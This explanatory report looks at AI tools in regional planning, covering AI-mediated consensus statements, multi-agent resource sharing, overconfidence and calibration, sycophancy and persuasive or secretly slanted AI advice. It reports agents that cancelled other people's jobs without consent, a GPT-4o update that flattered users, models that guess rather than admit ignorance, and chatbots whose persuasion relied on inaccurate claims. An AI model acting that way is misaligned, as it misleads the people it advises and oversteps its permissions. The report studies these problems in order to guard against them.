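*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the source for the numbers of drafts, notes that a group could choose from a huge and often infinite range of statements. The wording that would suit the group best may therefore not be among the 16 drafts.

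The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. For the main comparison, the researchers put 439 people into 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group as a mediator. The mediators received training, plus a bonus for each statement their group preferred to the machine's. Members still preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers corrected for their greater length. However, the mediators were not professionals and had no chance to revise their statements in response to criticism.

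The researchers also measured agreement within each group as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, roughly as if one person had changed sides in every fifth group. In a separate test, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups did not converge.

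Mediation therefore seems to help people agree in a way that reading other people's views does not, but it may not require AI, since groups converged by a similar amount in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The AI's main advantage may be that it produced a statement within seconds, while a person took several minutes. The AI could not check facts, so if a group's members were ill-informed, they could all end up liking an ill-informed statement.

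The team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. They discussed nine questions in three one-hour sessions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

### AI in live discussions

No outside team seems to have repeated the comparison with human mediators. Later experiments have tested chatbots that join a live conversation, and their results depend on the task.

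Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what its members knew to find the best one. A language model that did not know the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early favourites. With this help, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The region could use such a tool to help a call-centre manager share which contracts will lapse. But the experiment did not test whether the tool helps when members want different things or when the question has no right answer.

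In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 675 people, in groups of three, to divide money among nine charities, with and without an AI facilitator. The task has no right answer. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups agreed closely anyway, but they did affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with one type of facilitator than with none. The researchers suspect that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them.

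Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but participation was no more equal than without one. If the region used such a tool to divide its business grants, officials could not detect this kind of influence with a satisfaction survey. They would have to compare the results with those of groups that had no AI.

### Consulting thousands of people

Polis, an open-source website, lets far more people take part. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's, and the software groups people who vote alike. In 2015, a Taiwanese process called vTaiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate ride-hailing apps, and vTaiwan became the model for many later consultations. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) says that vTaiwan contributed to later legislation.

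Because Polis identifies groups, it can show which statements have support on both sides. Suppose 800 clerks and 200 employers vote in the region. 90% of the clerks and 20% of the employers support a tax on software, while 65% of the clerks and 60% of the employers support payments to firms that retrain their staff. The tax has more support overall, at 76% to 64%. Dong and colleagues instead score each statement by the lower of the two groups' rates, a measure that closely tracks the score Polis uses. The payments then score 60% and the tax 20%.

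In 2025 Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, used Polis to ask what people wanted to see there over the next 25 years. The consultation was open from 14 February to 17 March to anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. Government Technology reported 7,890 participants. They cast over a million votes on 3,940 ideas, according to Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*. Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google, supplied an AI tool called Sensemaker, which sorted the ideas by topic, as Consult does for the British government. Sensemaker also reported how far people agreed on each.

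These figures work out at roughly 130 votes per person, so the average participant judged about 3% of the ideas. The turnout was about 5% of the county's population of 150,000, though PBS compares it to 10% of Bowling Green's residents. People chose whether to take part, and the organisers do not seem to have published participants' ages, incomes or ethnic backgrounds, so it is unclear how well they represented the county. They were still a broader group than the county government usually hears from. Doug Gorman, who heads that government, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting might attract 23 people, 20 of them unhappy.

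A random sample can be a better guide to public opinion than a larger group of volunteers. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* reports that a national follow-up called We the People recruited about 2,500 Americans at random and made sure the sample was representative by age, race, party and education.

In Warren County, local leaders volunteering in eight groups combined residents' ideas with their own to produce the BG 2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which went to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. Its nine priorities cover popular subjects such as housing and transport, but also a shared regional brand and a concierge service for skilled workers considering a move there. The priorities are recommendations, and there is no clear sign yet that the county has adopted any measure because of the consultation. It is also hard to tell how much residents influenced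 the plan, because the leaders added their own ideas.

### One agent each or one for everyone

Even with AI summaries, people have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. Towns and unions might similarly send AI agents to bargain over a shared budget.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested how well agents share a resource when each works for a different person. They used four settings: a computing budget, a deadline for software fixes, a fully booked clinic with urgent patients, and joint orders or bookings. In each, they compared one agent that served everyone with a team of agents that each served one person and could message each other. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

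| Setting | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Software deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

For joint orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

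In the computing budget task, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent. In the joint orders, agents often paid before processing a message that contained the special request.

Simple rules fixed some of this. The clinic team's score rose to 95.3%, above the single agent's, when the team was told to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. Appointing a team leader helped with the computing budget, but letting only a leader pay for joint orders made almost no difference. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages did help with those orders.

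So giving every party a capable negotiating agent is not enough to produce a good deal. The five towns' agents could all wait for one another, just as the towns do. The agents would need rules about which one leads, what each must read before it commits money, and when it may change another's plans.

A single mediator for everyone is an alternative, but its task in the experiment was easier than a real negotiation. Every computing job had a preset value, so a best plan existed. The region's unions and employers disagree about how much each outcome is worth, and whoever instructs a shared agent could settle that dispute without them. A high total score can also hide unfair treatment. In the computing setting, the group usually scored higher in runs where agents interfered with other people's jobs without permission.

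Agents may also be too alike to represent different people well. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents, all using the same model, completed an average of 6.00 of 8 jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number, which gave it a reason to choose differently from the rest.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) found a similar lack of variety when groups of five AI agents discussed topics from 12 citizens' assemblies. By one measure, the agents' opinions were initially only about a third as varied as people's. Giving the agents personalities based on real participants made their opinions more varied than people's, but discussion still did not connect the agents' reasons to their preferences the way it tends to for people. A debate between AI representatives could therefore leave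 out much of the disagreement it was supposed to resolve.

### Minority views and vague wording

A summary can miss a minority's view because few people express it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test of 18 language models that included 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. The models' summaries were less faithful to people who thought their view differed from that of most Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was about 0.02 for opinions on AI and up to 0.08 for opinions on tariffs. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by 0.07. The scores came from another AI model, whose ratings matched people's only moderately well.

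The Habermas Machine did better on this point, apparently because its users could object. In groups that began divided, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Tessler and colleagues estimated that the minority's opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those revised after members' criticism. But members' views still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Planners who use AI summaries could add a similar round of criticism by sending each draft back to the people whose comments it covers.

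Agreement may also depend on vague wording. Everyone in the region might accept that "employers should support clerks who lose their jobs" and still disagree about whether a one-week online course would count as support. Dong and colleagues measure vagueness by asking people whether a policy permits specific cases. If x is the share who say the policy permits a case, they score disagreement about that case as 4x(1 − x). The score is 1 if opinion splits evenly, 0.36 if 90% are on one side, and 0 if everyone agrees.

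Vagueness had no significant link with support from both sides in four Polis consultations. The Habermas Machine's vaguer statements got fewer strong agreements and more lukewarm ones, but hardly any more support from opponents. So vagueness does not seem to explain the tools' success. The evidence is limited, because language models stood in for the people judging the cases, and in the one comparison with real people the correlation was only 0.48. A popular statement can also leave a dispute open without being especially vague. Before the region's unions and employers sign anything, they could go through ten specific cases to check that they read the text the same way.

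Flechtner calls the Habermas Machine's result "underdetermined", because people's rankings cannot show whether they reasoned their way to common ground or the program found wording that nobody minded. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to argue, and that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can include several opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. Such a record is useful to a planner, but it does not settle which college to build.

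### Taking part without power

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also covers a criticism from Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who argue that faith in technical solutions helps take the politics out of public decisions and bypass the organisations that normally speak for people. A union can call a strike or refuse to sign an agreement, whereas a clerk on a consultation website can write and vote on a question the organisers chose, and the organisers decide what to do with the answers.

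Consultations differ more in what the authorities do afterwards than in their software. Taiwan and Warren County both used Polis, but Taiwan's discussion contributed to legislation, while Warren County's has so far led to recommendations. Even if the region's residents agreed overwhelmingly on a tax on automation, they might not get one, because the national government sets taxes. Organisers could avoid some disappointment by stating in advance which decision the results will affect, and by explaining publicly why they reject a popular proposal.

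An agreement also needs a way to hold the parties to it. All five towns could endorse a statement that they should share the cost of the college, but each would still save 600,000 by not paying. A contract that took effect only if all five signed would change this, because a town that refused would lose the college and the million it stood to gain. An AI tool could help draft the terms, but a court or the regional government would have to enforce them.

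## How does overconfidence enter an AI-assisted plan?

Before the five towns sign a contract for a shared college, they will want to know how likely it is to succeed. An AI tool can give them an estimate in seconds, but it may well be too high. Overconfidence, which means stating more certainty than past accuracy justifies, starts with how companies train and test language models. It grows when a plan depends on several estimates, and the people who read the plan do not reliably correct for it.

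### Why language models guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rewards guessing. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about how many clerks a local insurer employs. Its expected score for guessing depends on what a mistake costs:

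- Mistakes cost nothing: 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0 = 0.3
- Mistakes cost three points: 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for "I don't know", a model should guess whenever wrong answers carry no penalty. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should guess only when its chance of being right is above 75%. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only when that chance is above t.

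Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, checked ten popular tests of AI models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might give some. So a developer who picks the version of a model with the best scores will tend to pick one that guesses. The researchers want the main tests to state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others.

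Some errors begin earlier, when a model learns to imitate text. It cannot work out a fact that follows no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first round of training. Many of the facts the region's planners need also follow no pattern. For example, the number of clerks at one insurer may appear in a single annual report, and a tool that fails to find the report can still produce a plausible number.

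Companies also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which adds to the overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of little use to someone planning for 2040.

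### Training for right answers

Companies improve models' reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. The reward usually depends only on whether the answer is right, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, this way. Its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model also solved more problems, but a measure of how far its confidence exceeded its accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

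Training can also reward calibration, but earlier attempts to do this made models worse at mathematics. Ma and colleagues show that when a model is overconfident, changes that improve its accuracy tend to worsen its calibration. They have the model write its solution and then its confidence, and reward the two separately. Across five mathematics tests, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.435 to 0.128, and accuracy was as good as with ordinary training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports another method that improved both accuracy and calibration.

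Developers can reduce a model's overconfidence through training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that they can set the rewards so that a model leans towards overconfidence or underconfidence. But this training needs many questions with known answers, and few policy questions have them.

A model's internal activity can also be a better guide to its reliability than its stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a small forecasting model made by Eternis, a company that took part in the research. They trained a "probe", a simple program that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether its forecast will prove right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the model's stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe's estimates.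 On two models from another developer, probes reduced the gap from 0.287 to 0.054 and from 0.255 to 0.102.

The probe's figures were better calibrated than the Eternis model's stated figures but no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, so the result does not show that the model internally distinguished them. For the other two models, the probes were trained to produce suitable figures using 3,945 questions with known outcomes. In a mathematics test where the researchers also adjusted a model's stated figures to fit known results, the adjusted figures were slightly better calibrated than the probe's. Planners who rent a commercial model usually cannot read its internal activity.

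When the researchers made a larger Eternis model answer immediately, its stated confidence was nearly the same as after reasoning, and it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions. Lengthy reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model has tested its first idea.

### How large the gap is

Overconfidence varies widely with the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering agents from six AI companies. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to solve them all.

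| Task | Stated confidence | Share right or solved |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, answers with 90–100% confidence) | about 98% | about 82% |
| Forecasting (Eternis model, highly confident forecasts) | 93% | 70% |
| Forecasting (Eternis model, fairly confident forecasts) | 75% | 44% |
| Solving 87 open problems (GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra) | 62% on average | 10% |

The open problems are the closest of these to a diffuse social problem, because nobody had solved them before. The model's probability estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of them, but it solved nine. It estimated a 90% chance of success for only one problem, which it then reduced to inequalities it could not prove. A plausible outline had looked like most of a solution, and the same could easily happen with a policy.

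The way the model chose the problems explains part of the gap. If some estimates are too high and others too low, a list of problems with high estimates will contain mostly overestimates. The region would have the same difficulty if it asked a tool for ten promising policies and then asked it how likely each was to work.

The model's ranking of the problems was still useful. The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, compared with five of the other 70. A planner might likewise use a model's figures to decide which policies to study first, without assuming they are accurate.

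Not every model is overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, had them state their confidence in each answer, and gave them Brier scores, on which lower is better. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two, was underconfident on all four types of question. But five of the 15 scored worse than the 0.1875 expected from someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence. The worst score came from one of Google's newest models in the test, so a recent model won't necessarily score well.

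Another test, by the firm Artificial Analysis (2025), measures how often models guess instead of admitting that they do not know. It asks 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answers wrongly as a share of those it either answers wrongly or declines to answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore answered about 41 wrongly and declined about six.

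Companies can evidently reduce guessing a lot. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not know an answer, it still guessed 51% of the time, down from 92% for its predecessor.

A low rate of invented facts is a good sign in a tool that looks up employment figures. It is weak evidence of good policy advice, because each question in the test has a known answer and a model can decline to answer. Nobody knows whether the retraining scheme will work, but the region has to act on some estimate. A model that rarely invents facts could still put the scheme's chance of success at 90% when 60% would be reasonable.

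### How errors build up in a plan

Suppose the region's plan works only if five things go right: the evidence summary is accurate, the forecast of job losses holds, the colleges find teachers, enough clerks enrol, and employers hire them. If each has a 90% chance and the five are independent, the plan has a 59% chance of working (0.9⁵). If the true chance of each is 70%, the plan's chance is 17% (0.7⁵). A plan that looked more likely than not to succeed will probably fail, although each estimate was only 20 percentage points too high. The Eternis model's highly confident forecasts were off by slightly more than 20 points.

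The steps of a real plan are rarely independent. A recession would discourage employers from hiring and might also cut the colleges' budgets. With links like this, the plan's chance of success is somewhere between 17%, the figure for five independent steps, and 70%, the figure if all five always succeeded or failed together. An AI tool can also link the steps by using the same wrong employment figure in every one.

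Backups can make a plan much more likely to succeed. If each step has an independent alternative that also has a 70% chance of working, both fail only 9% of the time. The chance that all five steps succeed is then 62% (0.91⁵). The region might therefore gain more from a reserve list of teachers than from a more accurate estimate of how many it can recruit.

People can also drop an estimate's qualifications as they pass it along to whoever makes the decision. If a tool gives a scheme a 75% chance of success, an analyst might write "likely to succeed" in a summary. A colleague who never saw the number might then write in the budget that the scheme "will" place 5,000 clerks in jobs.

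### What readers do with AI advice

Experiments show that people often accept wrong answers from AI and that the usual aids only partly help. The three experiments below used older systems, and none involved policy advice.

Stating uncertainty in plain words can help. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some of the AI's mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Expressions of uncertainty are useful only if the model produces them when it is likely to be wrong.

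Explanations helped less. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

An explanation may also leave out what produced the answer. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time from the material that the Eternis model read. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those cases the written reasoning changed no more than it normally varies. When they inserted a misleading article instead, the model adopted its claims and cited it on 81% of the questions. A planner who checked the citations could catch the misleading article, but not an influence that the reasoning never mentions.

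Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they always saw a second opinion beside it, whether from a person or another AI model, but they also rejected more good advice. In some cases, letting people decide when to ask another person for an opinion avoided this increase in rejected good advice.

### Remedies and their limits

Planners could tell a tool to answer only when it is at least 90% sure. This works if its confidence is accurate. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, a 90% threshold means that a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. A model that reports 93% confidence but is right 70% of the time would pass the threshold and lose an average of two points per answer (0.7 − 0.3 × 9). If the tool declines to answer, the planners still have to decide whether to build the college.

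Sending only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer can miss most errors. In the audit of six companies' agents, 120 of the 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80, so a team that reviewed only answers at or below 80 would have missed those 120. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that hallucinated answers carried higher confidence than other kinds of mistake. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) was a small study of a different task, guessing which text a seventeen-year-old had written. For five of its six models, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher for wrong answers. It would be safer to choose what to review by how much damage a mistake would do.

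Recalibration corrects a tool's forecasts using its track record. If 70 out of 100 earlier forecasts of 93% came true, the planner reads the next 93% as 70%. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to make such corrections to other models' forecasts. The corrections generally made the forecasts better calibrated and more accurate, and they also worked on questions from a prediction market that the small model had not trained on. But that model had learned from 7,824 questions with known outcomes, along with human forecasts of the same events, and no region has thousands of past cases of AI replacing clerks to learn from.

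A correction for overconfidence learned from elections or company news might be wrong for a large, diffuse social problem. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right, and that its self-assessment gets worse when conditions change. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists calibration under changed conditions as an unsolved problem. When the Eternis model was tested on questions from a news source unlike its training material, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew to 0.178 for its stated figures and 0.140 for the probe's.

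Asking several models can expose a disagreement, but they may all share the same mistake. Planners can also check one model against itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many errors are hard to detect without comparing a model's answers to related questions. If a tool gives a 70% chance that the region will have fewer than 40,000 clerical jobs in 2029, and in a separate conversation a 50% chance that it will have 40,000 or more, at least one figure is wrong because the two should add up to 100%. This check needs no past cases, but it cannot confirm a forecast, because answers of 90% and 10% add up to 100% even if the true chance is 50%.

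Recording forecasts in advance prevents anyone from adjusting them later and builds up the data needed for recalibration. Khaitan and colleagues could measure their model's overconfidence because it had given its probabilities before it tried the problems. The region could likewise record forecasts about next year's contracts and hiring.

A short track record can make an overconfident tool look well calibrated. If a tool's 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time, it still has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. Its chance of getting at least 45 out of 50 independent forecasts right is well under 1%. Even a long record on near-term questions is weak evidence of how reliable a forecast for 2040 is.

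For questions with no past cases, planners can instead work out how wrong a figure would have to be to change their decision. In the earlier choice between a small and a large retraining scheme, the decision changed at a 37.5% chance of fast job losses. If a tool estimates 5%, the true chance could be seven times as high without changing the choice. If it estimates 30%, being eight points too low would reverse the choice, so the planners should not decide on that figure alone.

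## Can AI advice manipulate planners or the public?

AI advice can push people towards a particular answer, such as the one they already prefer or one a lobbyist is paying for, whereas errors from an overconfident tool need not favour anyone. In experiments, advice that pushed one answer has changed people's opinions and how they divided a budget. People have also tried to sway real policies with automated messages, but no one has clearly shown that an attempt changed the outcome.

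Informing people means giving them relevant facts and leaving the judgement to them. Persuading means openly trying to change their minds. Manipulating means changing their minds by means that work only because they don't see what is going on, such as deceiving them or hiding who is speaking. Suppose the region's planners are considering the tax on employers that replace clerks with software. An assistant that sets out the evidence on both sides informs them. If an employers' association openly runs a chatbot that argues against the tax, the chatbot is trying to persuade them. If the chatbot invents a study or poses as a worried clerk, it is manipulating them.

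The size of the effect does not show whether people were manipulated, because a true argument can change their minds more than a lie. To detect manipulation, researchers also have to check what was false or hidden.

Bias can enter AI advice in four main ways. A model may flatter its user or have a built-in slant, and people may use AI to sway others or may plant material for AI tools to find.

### Flattery

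Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It can result from training on users' approval. The score a company trains its model to raise may combine measures such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it.

Suppose an official asks a model for comments on a weak retraining plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer has the higher total if approval makes up 20% of the score (0.82 to 0.66), but the flattering answer does if approval makes up half (0.75 to 0.70). The flattering answer scores higher whenever approval counts for more than about 43%, so a small change in approval's share near that point can change which kind of answer the model learns to give.

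On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had a problem of this kind. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update included a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

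OpenAI's checks had missed the model's sycophancy. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' response. Their approval was a poor check because OpenAI had also trained the model to win users' approval. A planning office that chooses a tool by asking staff which one they enjoy using could make the same mistake.

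OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch checks and promised to block releases over such behaviour even when users' ratings are good.

Researchers now measure several kinds of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews this work, including an early study in which larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. A newer test, SYCON Bench, measures how quickly a model changes its position when a user keeps pressing. An official who argues with a planning tool for long enough may get it to agree without offering new evidence. Another test, ELEPHANT, measures how much a model affirms the image users want to have of themselves.

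Training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to an April 2026 *Nature* article cited in *Pander Score* (2026). A *Science* article by Cheng and colleagues, cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), reports that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to help others and more dependent on the AI.

Planners can make flattery harder by not revealing which answer they want. Asking "What would happen if we doubled the college places?" is safer than asking "Why will doubling the college places work?" They can also present their own plan as a rival's and see whether the assessment changes.

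Training a model to resist its users can make it worse at updating when they are right, as the title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) indicates. If an official tells the tool that a call-centre contract lapsed last week, it should change its forecast. Suppose a tool receives 20 true corrections and 20 false ones. It accepts 18 of the true ones and 14 of the false ones, so it responds correctly 24 times out of 40. After training against sycophancy, it accepts only eight of the true ones and three of the false ones, so it responds correctly 25 times. The tool now rejects far more corrections but is hardly more reliable. A test that used only false corrections would have missed the increase in true corrections rejected.

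### Slanted advice

A model can also favour one side regardless of what its user thinks. The slant may come from the training text or from hidden instructions that the tool's supplier adds to every question.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested the effect of such instructions on 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States. Each person used a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, people played a city mayor dividing money between four services. They made a first allocation, sent it to the assistant for comment, discussed it and then made a final one. The table shows how each service's share changed, in percentage points, when the assistant's slant opposed the person's party.

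| Service | Democrats with a conservative assistant | Republicans with a liberal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Some of these changes might have happened with any assistant. Compared with the neutral version, the clear effects were on education and veterans among Democrats, and education and public safety among Republicans. If the region had a fund of 100 million, a shift of 5.7 points would move 5.7 million from one service to others.

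In the other task, people gave opinions on little-known subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The slanted assistants moved people's opinions in several cases, again even when those people belonged to the opposing party. On subjects that liberals tend to support, the neutral assistant also moved both parties in a liberal direction. A tool can therefore influence people without slanted instructions, as AI facilitators did in an earlier experiment when they changed how groups divided money between charities.

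The slanted assistants used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different subjects. The conservative version talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal version talked about fairness and vulnerable residents. A fact-checker would find little wrong with this kind of slant, because a model can produce it by mentioning some true things and leaving out others.

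About 54% of the people who had a slanted assistant recognised that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no significant sign that they were influenced any less. People who said they knew more than most about AI were somewhat less affected in one of the tests. Both results are weak evidence, because the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice a bias or to know about AI. The experiment also used an old model and measured only immediate effects.

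Making a first allocation did not protect people either, since everyone in the budget task had made one. But if the region's officials record their own allocation before they consult a tool, they can see how far they moved from it and ask which new fact justified the change. The region could also have several officials use tools with opposite instructions. If their final budgets differ by as much as those in the experiment, the officials are responding to the slant as well as to the evidence.

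### AI that argues a case

The largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on one of 707 political issues, exchanged two to ten messages with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no such conversation.

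On average, the conversations moved people by 9.4 points compared with the control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and about two fifths of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The researchers then compared different ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
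| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, companies' own finished models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to pick replies. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about six points to nine, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. A lobbying group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading AI company's help.

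Giving the model information about the individual increased persuasion surprisingly little. Some well-known techniques, such as appealing to a person's own moral values, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective instruction was to provide information, and each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

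The claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. The researchers used an AI system to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, conversations averaged 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

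The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more convincing. The inaccuracies apparently arise because a model made to produce many facts runs out of true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the automatic checker's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), so a planning office could use similar software to check a lobbyist's claims. This would catch many errors, but the remaining material might still be almost as persuasive.

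The same ability can correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds with evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading. Persuasive AI can therefore be accurate, at least when it argues for a well-supported conclusion. Whether it informs or misleads the public depends largely on what the people instructing it want the public to believe.

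Outside an experiment, the main obstacle is getting people to take part. The British participants were paid, and few residents would choose to discuss an automation tax with a chatbot for nine minutes. If 5% of the region's residents did so and their support moved by 9.4 points, average support for the tax would change by less than half a point, and about 0.2 points of that change would remain a month later. Officials may be easier to reach, because they use AI tools at work and a few of them can decide a policy. The experiment did not test officials, who may know more about a subject and be harder to persuade.

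### Fake public comments

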